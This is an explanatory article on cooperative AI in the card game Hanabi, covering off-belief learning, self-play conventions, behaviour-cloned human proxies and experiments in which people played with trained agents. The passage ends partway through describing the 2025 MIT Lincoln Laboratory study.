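# Playing with people: grounded reasoning, human-anchored policies and the evidence from Hanabi

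## What is grounded play, and why is it tested on people with Hanabi?

Grounded play is a way of cooperating in which a player uses only what a partner's actions reveal under the rules of the game and infers nothing from why the partner chose them. AI researchers study it mainly through Hanabi, a card game in which teammates see each other's cards but not their own, and may communicate about them only through a small supply of hints. The literal content of a hint is *grounded information*. Any meaning partners attach to an action beyond its literal content is a *convention*.

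Conventions make a team efficient but fail when partners do not share them. This occasionally causes trouble for people, but it is a severe problem for programs that have learned to cooperate by playing with copies of themselves. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One trains agents on grounded information first and lets them build further inferences only on that base. Off-belief learning, the best-known method of this kind, trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed, initially random policy had chosen them. The other starts from records of human games and keeps the agent's play close to what people do.

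### The rules of Hanabi

The French designer Antoine Bauza published Hanabi in 2010. The two-player game uses a deck of 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so that only the partner can read them. The team builds one stack for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds. The maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible.

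On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one in its colour. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, a player names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, so the partner also learns which cards do not match. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team recovers a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a replacement. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out.

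Hints are scarce by design. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, which proposed the game as an AI benchmark, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight it starts with, 17 it gains by discarding, and four it gains by completing stacks (the fifth completed stack ends the game). The team wants to play 25 cards, and a player needs both colour and rank to know a card fully. One hint can cover several cards, but they conclude that literal information still cannot identify all 25. A team that wants a very high score must therefore convey more through its actions than their literal content, or play some cards without knowing exactly what they are.

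### One hint, two readings

Suppose the game has just begun and the table is empty, so only a 1 can be played. The partner points at one of the player's cards and says "green". The player sees no green cards in the partner's hand, so the card could be any of the ten green cards, three of which are 1s. Going by the literal content of the hint, the card is playable with probability 3/10, and the player loses a life if it is not.

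Now suppose the pair has agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play. "Green" then means "green, and play it", so the card must be a green 1 and the player can put it down at once. This uses one hint token instead of two, since a cautious grounded player would have waited for a second hint about the rank. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with this convention.

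The convention hurts the players instead of helping them if only one of them follows it. If a partner who doesn't follow it says "green" to protect the only green 5, a player who does will play that card too early, losing the card, a life and any chance of finishing the green stack.

The two readings differ by one factor in a calculation. A player's *belief* about their hidden cards is the set of hands they might hold, with a probability for each. A player who reasons about the partner weights each possible hand by how likely the partner would be to give this hint if the player held that hand. Under the convention above, that likelihood is zero for a green 4, so the green 4 is ruled out. A grounded player omits this factor and keeps every hand consistent with the hint, weighting each by the number of ways the unseen cards could form it.

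In Hanabi, a computer can calculate this grounded belief exactly. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an example from later in a game. Hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank between 2 and 5, and the player's other cards carry no hints. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After excluding every copy in view, the player is left with eight cards that this one could be. One is a red 2 and two are blue 4s, so the chance of success is 3/8. If players in that position succeed much more often than that, their partners' choices have probably conveyed information beyond the hints' literal meaning.

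People do seem to look for extra meaning in a hint, even without a formal agreement. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners in their first game will confidently play a card they only partly know, because they assume that a teammate who pointed it out must have had a reason. So a grounded partner makes no use of a habit that most people have from the start. Whether this hurts the team's play much is an empirical question.

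### Why agents that train with themselves fail with strangers

A *policy* is a rule that takes everything a player has seen so far and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. In *self-play*, a policy plays with a copy of itself. During training, the program plays both seats in many games and adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the score. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

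Those are contests between two opponents with strictly opposed interests, where an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side can improve on alone) guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Bard and colleagues point out that cooperation offers no such guarantee; how good a cooperative policy is depends on the partner.

A toy game shows how self-play goes wrong. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues ask two strangers to choose one of ten levers each. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained in self-play always matches its own copy, so it settles on one of the nine. A second agent, trained separately, does the same and probably chooses a different lever. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so the two agents match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would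 have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but self-play never finds that choice because it scores less than the others within a single training run.

Hanabi has many such levers. Any hint can stand for almost any instruction if both players agree on it, and players from the same training run always do. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduced the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, which was among the strongest self-play methods of its time. In the results table of the off-belief paper, SAD agents average 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 in *cross-play*, where agents from separate training runs play together. The paper scores a game as zero if the players lose all their lives, so the low average probably reflects many games lost this way and few that ended with two or three points.

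The private codes behind the collapse are sometimes visible. In the Other-Play experiments, Hu and colleagues found one SAD agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card", and neither meaning had anything to do with the colour.

V(A, B) is the average score when policies A and B play as partners. A training method's self-play score is the average of V(A, A) over the policies it produces, and its cross-play score is the average of V(A, B) over pairs of policies it produced independently. A wide gap between the two scores is good evidence of private conventions. However, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) note in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game the players used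 it.

Cross-play tests *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating at first meeting with a partner that someone else trained independently by the same method. *Ad hoc teamwork* is broader and harder, because it means cooperating without preparation with any unfamiliar partner, including a person. Hu and colleagues proposed cross-play as a convenient proxy for play with people, but their own trial suggests that success in one may not predict success in the other. The self-play agent they chose for the trial scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. (The 2.52 comes from a set of twelve agents whose networks also differed in design.) Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, then played one game each with the agent and averaged 9.15. Agents from near-identical training runs can evidently share conventions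 that human players don't know.

### People, and programs that stand in for them

Hanabi is hard, and suits tests with people, largely because players cannot talk, gesture or explain themselves. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, a study with 241 participants at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) argue that these restrictions remove many of the things that usually influence people's reactions to a machine, leaving them little but the partner's play to judge. The restrictions also make it easy to hide who the partner is. In one of the experiments behind *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, and learned what kind of partner they had only after finishing both rounds. The drawback is that Hanabi omits most of what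 human teams do to recover from a misunderstanding, such as asking a question.

Tests of this kind are slow, expensive and hard for other laboratories to repeat, so much of the evidence comes from a *human proxy*, a program that is trained on human games and stands in for a person. The usual starting point is *behaviour cloning*, in which a neural network learns to predict a player's next action from the record of the game as that player saw it. The resulting policy imitates the average habits in the data, including mistakes. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned behaviour from more than 100,000 two-player games on an online platform, then trained the proxies further because plain clones play badly in positions that the records do not contain.

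A cloned policy can also serve as a training partner. A *best response* to a given partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. Researchers approximate one by keeping the clone unchanged in one seat and training an agent in the other by reinforcement learning. If the clone were a perfect copy of human play, a best response to it would be the ideal partner for people. No clone is perfect, so results with one are evidence about people only to the extent that it behaves like them. Some failings are hard to see in a score. Siu and colleagues suspect, for instance, that agents built from human records miss what happens when a person loses trust in a teammate halfway through a game.

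### Two ways of keeping score

Studies of Hanabi score lost games differently. If a team has placed 18 cards when it loses its third life, it scores 0 under the published rules as Bard and colleagues apply them. The off-belief paper and the proxy tests of Dizdarević and colleagues use the same rule. The team keeps its 18 points in the Other-Play trial with people and under the rules of the MIT Lincoln Laboratory study. Fukushima and colleagues call the first method *strict* scoring and the second *partial* scoring.

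The choice between strict and partial scoring makes little difference for well-matched partners, because they seldom lose all three lives. For strangers, it can matter more than anything else. In the Other-Play trial, which used partial scoring, people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the first agent and 85% with the second. Strict scoring would count those games as zeros, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75 even if every other game had been perfect. The Other-Play agent would very likely still have scored higher, but a reader who compared its 15.75 with a strict score from another study would badly misjudge both.

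Both scoring rules are defensible. Hu and colleagues thought partial scoring more appropriate for partners who have never met, presumably because it still counts the cooperation that came before the final mistake. Strict scoring shows how much damage a misunderstanding does, which is arguably the point of testing strangers. The rule may also change how players behave, since a player who keeps the points has less reason to be careful with the last life.

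Differences between human testers also make results hard to compare across studies. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) anchored their agent to human games and used strict scoring. They declined to compare their results with the Other-Play figures because of the scoring rule and because the choice of human testers greatly affects the scores. Members of a board game club are different partners from Hanabi enthusiasts on a Discord server. Comparisons within one study, with the same scoring rule and pool of players, deserve far more weight than comparisons across studies.

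### Two questions

Off-belief learning produces agents in levels. Level 1 is purely grounded play. Levels 2 to 4 add inferences about the partner, and each interprets past actions as if the level below had chosen them. None of the levels uses human games. Agents anchored to human data form a separate family, and they can learn a convention because people follow it, even if no one could have derived it from the rules. Some human conventions may be arbitrary in this way, like driving on the left. Others may follow from assuming that a partner means to be helpful, so an agent could arrive at them without human data.

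Does grounding, alone or as the base of such a hierarchy, make an agent a better partner for people? Does human data add something that grounding cannot?

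## How does off-belief learning work, and how does it fare with an imitated human?

Self-play produces private codes because a hint's meaning and the partner's choice of when to give it depend on each other.

Off-belief learning breaks the circular dependence between interpreting actions and choosing them by fixing the method of interpretation in advance. The agent interprets every past action as if a known base policy had chosen it, whoever really did. It then picks its own action assuming that all players will follow the new policy from now on. If the base policy is random, a hint carries only its literal content, but the agent can still learn to give useful hints and to use the ones it gets.

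### The calculation

Call the base policy π₀ and the new policy π₁. A player has seen a history h, which contains the partner's cards, every action so far and what each hint pointed out. Several full games, hidden cards included, could lie behind the same history; let s stand for one of them. Hu and colleagues start from a belief about s:

B₀(s | h) = the probability of s, given h, if π₀ had chosen every past action.

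Let V₁(s) be the average number of points still to come if everyone follows π₁ from s onwards. The *counterfactual value* of the history is

V(h) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) · V₁(s).

The value is counterfactual because it joins a past that did not happen, in which π₀ made the moves, to a future in which π₁ makes them. The value of a single action a has the same form:

Q(h, a) = Σₛ B₀(s | h) · [r(s, a) + V₁(s′)].

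Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action, and s′ is the game after it (with an average over the possible cards if the player draws one). A *softmax* then turns these values into the probabilities of the new policy:

π₁(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(h, b)/T).

The sum runs over all legal actions b, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T is a positive number that sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. With T = 0.5, an action worth one point more than another is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. As T approaches zero, the policy almost always takes the best action.

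The players who score the future points in V₁ also interpret the past through π₀. A player considering a coded hint must therefore expect the partner not to decode it. The partner will still make good use of a hint's literal content, so informative hints are still worth giving.

### What the base policy guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that a base policy and a temperature determine exactly one new policy. The formula for π₁ uses V₁, which itself depends on π₁, but every game has a last move, so the proof can work backwards from there. At the last move there is no future to value, so Q depends only on the reward and the belief, and the belief depends only on π₀. This determines π₁ for every possible last move, then for the move before it, and so on back to the start of the game. The proof would fail for self-play, where the belief at the last move depends on the policy at earlier moves,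 which has not yet been determined.

Two teams that have never met can therefore compute π₁ separately, and their agents will score as well together as each would with a copy of itself. In theory, this solves zero-shot coordination.

A unique policy can still be poor, though. The proof of uniqueness requires players to move one at a time. If they move simultaneously, as in the game with ten levers, there are no past actions to interpret and the method is just self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in order and hiding the first player's move from the second. In the lever game, the second player would then assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. Each of the nine 1-point levers would be worth 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever only 0.09, so at a low temperature the second player avoids the one lever that strangers could agree on. The first player anticipates this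 and avoids that lever too. They match one time in nine and average 0.11, the same as self-play agents score with strangers.

The second result is that the new policy is almost never worse than the base. If J(π) is the average score when everyone plays π, and t_max is the largest number of moves in a game, the paper gives the bound

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max · T/e.

The proof replaces π₀ with π₁ one move at a time, starting from the end of the game. At each replacement, the earlier moves still come from π₀, so the belief is correct, and choosing better actions under a correct belief cannot lower the average. The only loss comes from the softmax, which sometimes picks a worse action. The paper bounds this loss at T/e per move, which is slightly too small when a player has three or more actions. For example, if one action is worth 0 and two others are worth −T each, the softmax averages −0.42T,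 while T/e is 0.37T. A bound of T · ln N does hold for N actions, so the possible loss still shrinks to zero as the temperature approaches zero.

The third result is that if π₀ ignores private information, π₁ becomes an *optimal grounded policy* as the temperature approaches zero. This is the best way to play for someone who draws no inference from a partner's choices and expects the same of everyone else. It happens because a base policy that ignores the hidden cards is equally likely to give a particular hint whatever those cards are, so the factor that separated the two readings of "green" is the same for every possible hand and cancels out.

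Any policy of this kind would work in theory, even one that always tries the same action. Hu and colleagues used a uniformly random policy because it produces more varied games, which helps in training. In Hanabi, a random player's choices are still slightly informative, because a hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. The effect was tiny in simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, where plays with such a partner failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted.

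### Paying to show the pet

Hu and colleagues designed a small game that shows how off-belief learning differs from self-play. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on, leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Bob then either guesses the pet, winning 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, or ends the game for 0.5 points.

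A team does best by agreeing on a code for the light, since using the light loses no points and the team then scores 10 every time. Self-play finds such a code, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. When the researchers paired players from ten separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

In level 1 of off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice acted at random, so he learns nothing from the light. A guess would be equally likely to win or lose 10, for an average of 0, so he bails out for 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly. Alice therefore gets 0.5 for using the light, 1 for ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 whichever training runs the two players come from.

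Grounded play scores 5 points, half as much as a perfect code, but the players don't have to agree on anything beforehand. It scores 5 points less than using the light with a partner who shares the code, but 5 more on average with a stranger, who would have to guess what the light meant and so would average 0.

A comparison with *cognitive hierarchies*, an older idea from behavioural game theory, shows why off-belief learning treats past and future differently. In a cognitive hierarchy, each level assumes that its partners play at lower levels, in the future as well as the past. At the first level, Alice expects Bob to act at random even after seeing the pet. Bob's three options then average (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17 points, which is too little to justify spending 5, so Alice ends the game for 1 point. In the experiment, the higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy moved to arbitrary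 codes without first reaching the grounded solution.

Higher levels of off-belief learning had problems in this game too. Runs began to differ from one another, although the theory allows only one answer. Level 1 almost never uses the light, so level 2 has to infer its meaning from very rare events. A little noise in those estimates can push Bob towards "cat" or "dog", and each further level amplifies it.

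### Training on imagined hands

An exact calculation is out of the question for Hanabi, where the number of possible histories is far too large. Hu and colleagues approximate it with two neural networks, one for the belief and one for the values:

1. The base policy plays many games with itself, and the program records every hand. From these records the *belief model* learns to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen, one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest.
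2. Copies of the current π₁ play a real game. At each turn, the acting player chooses an action.
3. The belief model draws a hand that the player might hold if π₀ had chosen all the past actions. This hand replaces the real one in an imagined copy of the game. From the player's seat, the two games look the same.
4. The program carries out the chosen action in the imagined game and lets the partner reply there with π₁. It adds the points from both moves to the estimated value of the player's next turn.
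5. The program adjusts π₁'s estimate of the action's value towards this total. The real game then continues with the action the player chose.

The imagined moves in the third and fourth steps are called a *fictitious transition*, and they stop conventions from forming. Suppose that, early in training, a partner happens to give colour hints only about playable cards. An ordinary self-play agent would learn that playing a card after the hint "green" always works, and a convention would form. In the moves imagined at the start of a game, however, the hinted card could be any of the ten green cards, so playing it fails seven times in ten. The agent therefore learns to take the hint to mean only that the card is green.

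Hu and colleagues considered simpler designs. One would let π₀ play up to some move and π₁ afterwards, which makes the belief correct by construction. But random players seldom get far in Hanabi, so the program would rarely practise the positions that good players reach. Another would give an ordinary self-play agent the grounded belief as an extra input. They reject this because the agents would still develop conventions, and the input would no longer mean what it was supposed to.

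### What level 2 infers that level 1 cannot

Each higher level uses the level below as its base policy. At every level the agent expects competent play in the future, so additional levels let it infer more from past play without having to assume that its partner plays worse than it does.

Level 1 chooses actions purposefully, so its choices reveal information. If a partner passes up an action that looks good, level 2 infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it, whereas level 1 would infer nothing.

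Hints also gain meaning from one level to the next. When a level 1 agent wants its partner to play a card, it may name either the colour or the rank first. Hu and colleagues found that it chooses whichever leaves the partner with the better chance of holding a playable card, judged from public information alone. The belief model for level 2 learns this pattern, and level 2 then plays some cards because of it. This makes level 2's own hints more regular, so level 3 can infer more from them. A convention such as "green means play it" can thus develop from helpful hinting, without prior agreement or human game data.

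Fukushima and Puphal found that off-belief learning policies up to the fifth level don't learn the human habit of using a hint about one card to convey something about another.

### The scores with Clone Bot

Hu and colleagues built Clone Bot to test how the agents would fare with people. It is a behaviour-cloned network trained on 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They shuffled the colours at random during training, which made the training data more varied and raised the network's score with a copy of itself from 19.93 to 21.01. Clone Bot always takes the action it predicts a person would be most likely to take.

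The main comparison was with Other-Play, which trains partners who see the colours under different names so that they cannot base codes on a particular colour. The second was with *k-level reasoning*, a cognitive hierarchy in which each level trains to be the best partner for the level just below. All results are averages over five training runs under strict scoring.

| Agent | With its own copy | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
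|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, two players who infer nothing from each other's choices still score 20.92 out of 25, even though hints are too scarce to identify every card. They manage this partly by gambling late in the game. With lives to spare, level 1 sometimes plays a card it knows nothing about, but it stops doing so when one life remains.

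With Clone Bot, level 1 scores five points more than Other-Play, even though Other-Play scores higher when each is paired with a copy of itself. The self-play method SAD scored 0.83 with Clone Bot. Level 1's half-point lead over k-level reasoning means little, because the k-level average has a standard error of 1.91.

Purely grounded play (level 1) does clearly worse with the imitated human than the higher levels built on it. Level 2 scores 2.47 points more than level 1, and the next two levels together add only 0.73. Most of the benefit comes from the assumption added at level 2, that a partner who gives a hint has a sensible reason for it, which fits how beginners play.

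Less encouragingly, the table also shows that at every level the agent scores 7.3 to 7.4 points less with Clone Bot than with its own copy. Each improvement carries over to the imitated human almost in full, but four levels of reasoning do not narrow the gap. Clone Bot reaches 21 points with a partner that shares its habits, so it is not simply a weak player.

Lost games seem to account for most of the shortfall. In *Off-Team Learning*, a 2022 follow-up, Cui, Hu and colleagues counted 6,144 games in which a level 4 agent and Clone Bot lost all three lives and so scored zero. That is about a quarter of the total, which was apparently 25,000 games (5,000 for each of five agents). The pairs averaged 16.19 overall, so they must have averaged about 21.5 in the games they did not lose. The off-belief agent caused only 663 of the losses. Clone Bot caused the other 89%, perhaps because it played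 cards that the agent had pointed out for some other purpose. If so, the agent is fairly safe at reading human-like hints, and most of the losses come from Clone Bot misreading the agent's hints.

The hierarchy also favours some conventions over others. Hu and colleagues tested two trained agents with strong habits: Rank Bot, which hints at playable cards by rank, and Color Bot, which hints at them by colour. From level 1 to level 4, the score with Color Bot rises from 13.21 to 21.78. With Rank Bot it rises from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then falls to 14.46 at level 4. Higher levels evidently build habits that suit some partners better than others, so it was partly luck that the score with Clone Bot, which mixes colour and rank hints, also rose.

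The advantage of the hierarchy is less clear with three players. Levels 1 to 4 score 13.10, 14.09, 13.96 and 13.88 with Clone Bot, against 12.18 for Other-Play. Level 2 scores highest, but the standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.5, so even its lead over level 1 could be due to chance. A team of three Clone Bots scores 17.46.

### A rival that the table undersold

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, attributed the weakness of the k-level agents in that comparison to training one level at a time. Each level practised with a finished, unchanging partner and learned that partner's quirks. The level 5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agents from their own training run but 17.04 with those from other runs, and the share of games lost by running out of lives rose from 0.4% to about 20%.

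The remedy was to train all the levels at once. Each agent then practises with a partner that keeps changing, so there are fewer stable quirks to exploit and the literal content of hints matters more. The score with Clone Bot rose from 13.03 to 15.86. A further agent, trained as a partner for all the levels together with most weight on the top two, reached 16.59. The same table gives 16.00 for off-belief learning at level 4. (Scores for level 4 differ a little between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are safe.)

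Off-belief learning is therefore not the only method that scores this well with an imitated human. Both it and the k-level hierarchy start from a random policy and add inferences level by level, and what they share may matter more than the details. But level 1 of the k-level hierarchy scores less than 4 points with Clone Bot, because it assumes that its partner will keep playing at random. Level 1 of off-belief learning interprets past moves just as literally but assumes good play in the future, and it scores 13.56. Off-belief learning also scored higher in cross-play, with 23.76 points against 23.29 for the best k-level agent.

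Off-belief learning has since become a common standard of comparison for methods that learn without records of human play. Dizdarević and colleagues chose it as a baseline for their 2025 challenge, although it uses none of the human games they supply.

### When the belief model meets unfamiliar play

The belief model learns from games played by the base policy but is used in games played by the new one. This mismatch is worst at level 1, where the base policy plays at random. Random players lose their lives early and score close to zero, while a trained level 1 agent plays long games worth about 20 points. The model must therefore predict hands in late positions that it hardly ever saw in training.

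Some of these guesses are impossible, such as a red card in a place where a hint has ruled out red. The original program hid this problem by checking each guessed hand against the hints and rejecting invalid ones. *Off-Team Learning* exposed it by removing the check and giving the team two lives instead of three. The ordinary belief model then produced a valid hand on only about 83% of turns during level 1 training, and the level 1 agents scored 16.71 in cross-play.

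The first repair trains the belief model on positions that the new policy reaches. Records of those games can't be used directly, because the model would learn what the new policy's actions reveal instead of what the base policy's would. The program therefore takes a position from a game by the new policy, uses the belief model to generate a plausible hand, and lets the base policy make the next move in that imagined game. This produces a training example with a realistic position and a latest move that comes from the base policy. Accuracy at one move thus supports accuracy at the next. When half the training games were of this kind, the share of valid hands rose above 99.5% and the level 1 score in cross-play rose to 21.15. At level 3, the repair raised the score from 22.53 to 23.83.

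*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) pursues a similar goal by a different method. It trains one belief model on games played by many policies, so that the training data covers more kinds of play.

*Off-Team Learning* makes a second repair by giving the policy itself wider experience. An off-belief agent interprets all past actions as if the base policy had chosen them, so it can practise with any partner without picking up that partner's codes. Each level practises with the levels directly above and below it. In standard Hanabi, cross-play scores under the original method peaked at 24.10 on level 3 and slipped to 23.99 by level 5. With the wider practice and a more robust belief model, scores kept rising and reached 24.30.

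The gain with Clone Bot was smaller. For this test, the agent also practised in positions from 3,200 games that Clone Bot had played, and its score rose from 16.19 to 16.64. Both figures have standard errors of about 0.2, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop in lost games, from 6,144 to 5,239, is stronger evidence of improvement. The number of losses caused by the agent fell from 663 to 473.

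This agent now uses human data indirectly, since its practice positions come from an imitation of people. It uses them only to get used to the situations that human-like play leads to, and still ignores what Clone Bot's choices might reveal about the hidden cards. Clone Bot supplied the practice positions and was also the test partner, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would play with partners who have other habits.

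### Does it survive a change of implementation?

The uniqueness theorem implies that two laboratories that agree on a base policy and a temperature should end up with compatible agents even if they share no code. Cross-play tests usually check a weaker claim, because they pair agents from the same program that differ only in their random starting points, and that program may reflect choices another team would not make.

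The closest thing to a second laboratory's attempt at off-belief learning is in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), which reimplements the method with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. In cross-play, its level 6 agents score 24.30 with two players, and its level 4 agents score 24.47 with three, well above the original's three-player score of 23.02. The method clearly works when others implement it. However, each score comes from agents of the same implementation playing together, so the scores don't show whether agents from the new implementation would play well with agents from the original.

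The same paper gives evidence that good cross-play in Hanabi doesn't require grounded training. Plain PPO includes a bonus for *entropy*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied while it learns. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, two-player agents average 15.45 in cross-play. At 0.05 they average 24.45, higher than any version of off-belief learning in the comparison. Varied play makes it hard for agents to settle on an arbitrary code, much as a changing partner does in k-level training.

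A variant of the pet game by Forkel and colleagues shows a limit of this shortcut. In their version, showing the pet deducts 8 points and either player can bail out for 1 point. Showing the pet is still the best plan for strangers, since 10 − 8 = 2 is more than 1. But it is worthwhile only if Bob almost always guesses correctly afterwards, and an entropy bonus large enough to prevent codes makes Bob so erratic that Alice bails out instead. The off-belief calculation avoids this problem at a low temperature, because Bob's choice after seeing the pet is then nearly certain.

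In August 2026, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues published the first systematic test of changes in implementation, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They built 22 versions of Other-Play by varying the type of network, the learning schedule and other details that programmers often choose without comment. They trained eight agents with each version to play Yokai, another cooperative game with hidden information. They dropped half the versions for playing too poorly even with copies of themselves. Among the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error.

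The result supports the usual form of cross-play test, at least for competent agents and for variations that a single team thought of. It does not extend to off-belief learning, which Wolski and colleagues name as an open case. More could go wrong there, because two teams would each have to train a belief model and a policy for every level, and in the pet game small errors at one level were enough to produce different results at the next.

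## What happened when people played with off-belief agents?

Clone Bot imitates how people play, but it can't show whether they would lose patience with a partner or which partner they would prefer. Based on its scores, Hu and colleagues predicted in 2021 that off-belief agents would probably do much better than Other-Play agents with real people, but they didn't test this. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later did, and published the results in 2025. A 2021 experiment with other agents had already shown that people can score well with a partner and still dislike playing with it.

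### Other-Play meets people

In 2020, the researchers who introduced Other-Play tested it with 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The researchers told the players nothing about either agent and alternated which one came first. Because some shuffles are much harder than others, two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The person with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three, with two ties. Leaving out the ties, a split at least that favourable to Other-Play would occur about four times in a thousand if neither agent had an advantage.

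Other-Play was clearly a better partner than self-play, but self-play was a weak baseline. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues noted that hand-written agents had already averaged about 15 points in experiments with hundreds of people, and that the 2020 trial had measured only the score. They therefore compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest hand-written Hanabi program of the time. SmartBot follows fixed rules written by the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer, which include common human conventions. The team expected people to score more with Other-Play and to prefer it.

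Twenty-nine adults took part. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. After every game they used a seven-point scale to rate twelve statements, such as whether they felt comfortable playing with the agent and understood its intentions. At the end they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

The analysis found no difference in score between the agents (p = 0.709), though with so few people, and with scores that depend heavily on the deal, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Participants' preferences were much clearer. They favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better Hanabi player. They were split on the eighth, which asked which agent caused more mental effort. Their comments suggest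 that low effort did not reflect well on Other-Play, because some of them had given up on working with it. One complained, after it ignored several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, but all three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of the three had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

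The 19 experienced players, who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7, gave Other-Play lower marks for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the 10 novices did. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult. They also point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners trained in the same way, and people are not trained that way.

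The results did not settle whether people could like playing with any agent that had learned the game without records of human games. Agents trained with off-belief learning were obvious candidates, since the method was designed to avoid the private codes that make self-play agents hard to understand.

### A public demo, but no published results

In April 2022, three of the researchers behind off-belief learning invited the public to play with one of their agents online. In Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), they wrote that many Hanabi players had found such agents more intuitive than earlier ones.

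The announcement includes no player count, survey or scores to support this. It also doesn't identify the earlier agents or state whether players knew which kind they were playing with. The claim rests on the impressions of people who built the agents and had presumably heard from some of the players. The only measured improvement the announcement mentions came from games with an imitated human.

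### How the MIT Lincoln Laboratory study worked

In the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues looked for measurements, taken without human players, that would predict which agents people like. They gathered a large pool of publicly available Hanabi agents and had each pair play 125 games. They then chose eight agents that differed widely on these measurements and tested them with people.

Three of the eight were off-belief agents: level 1 (purely grounded play), level 2, and level 4, which had done best in games with agents of the same type. Two others were also trained by reinforcement learning: Other-Play, and Any-Play, which adds a reward for diversity during training. Two were hand-written programs: SmartBot, which had also been in the 2021 experiment, and HolmesBot. The last was RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random.

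Participants came mainly from an MIT pool of research volunteers and from university mailing lists. They watched a video of the rules and answered questions about sample positions, and those who got too many wrong could not continue. The researchers analysed results from 241 of the 245 people who finished, because a server fault had lost the scores of the other four.

Each participant played four games with one agent and then four with another. The software chose both agents and their order at random, and labelled them only "first bot" and "second bot". The researchers treated the first game with each agent as practice and discarded it. Participants earned five dollars for taking part, plus a dollar for each point of their average score in the remaining games, so a perfect average would have earned 30 dollars in total. This gave them a reason to care about points as well as how pleasant the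 partner was.

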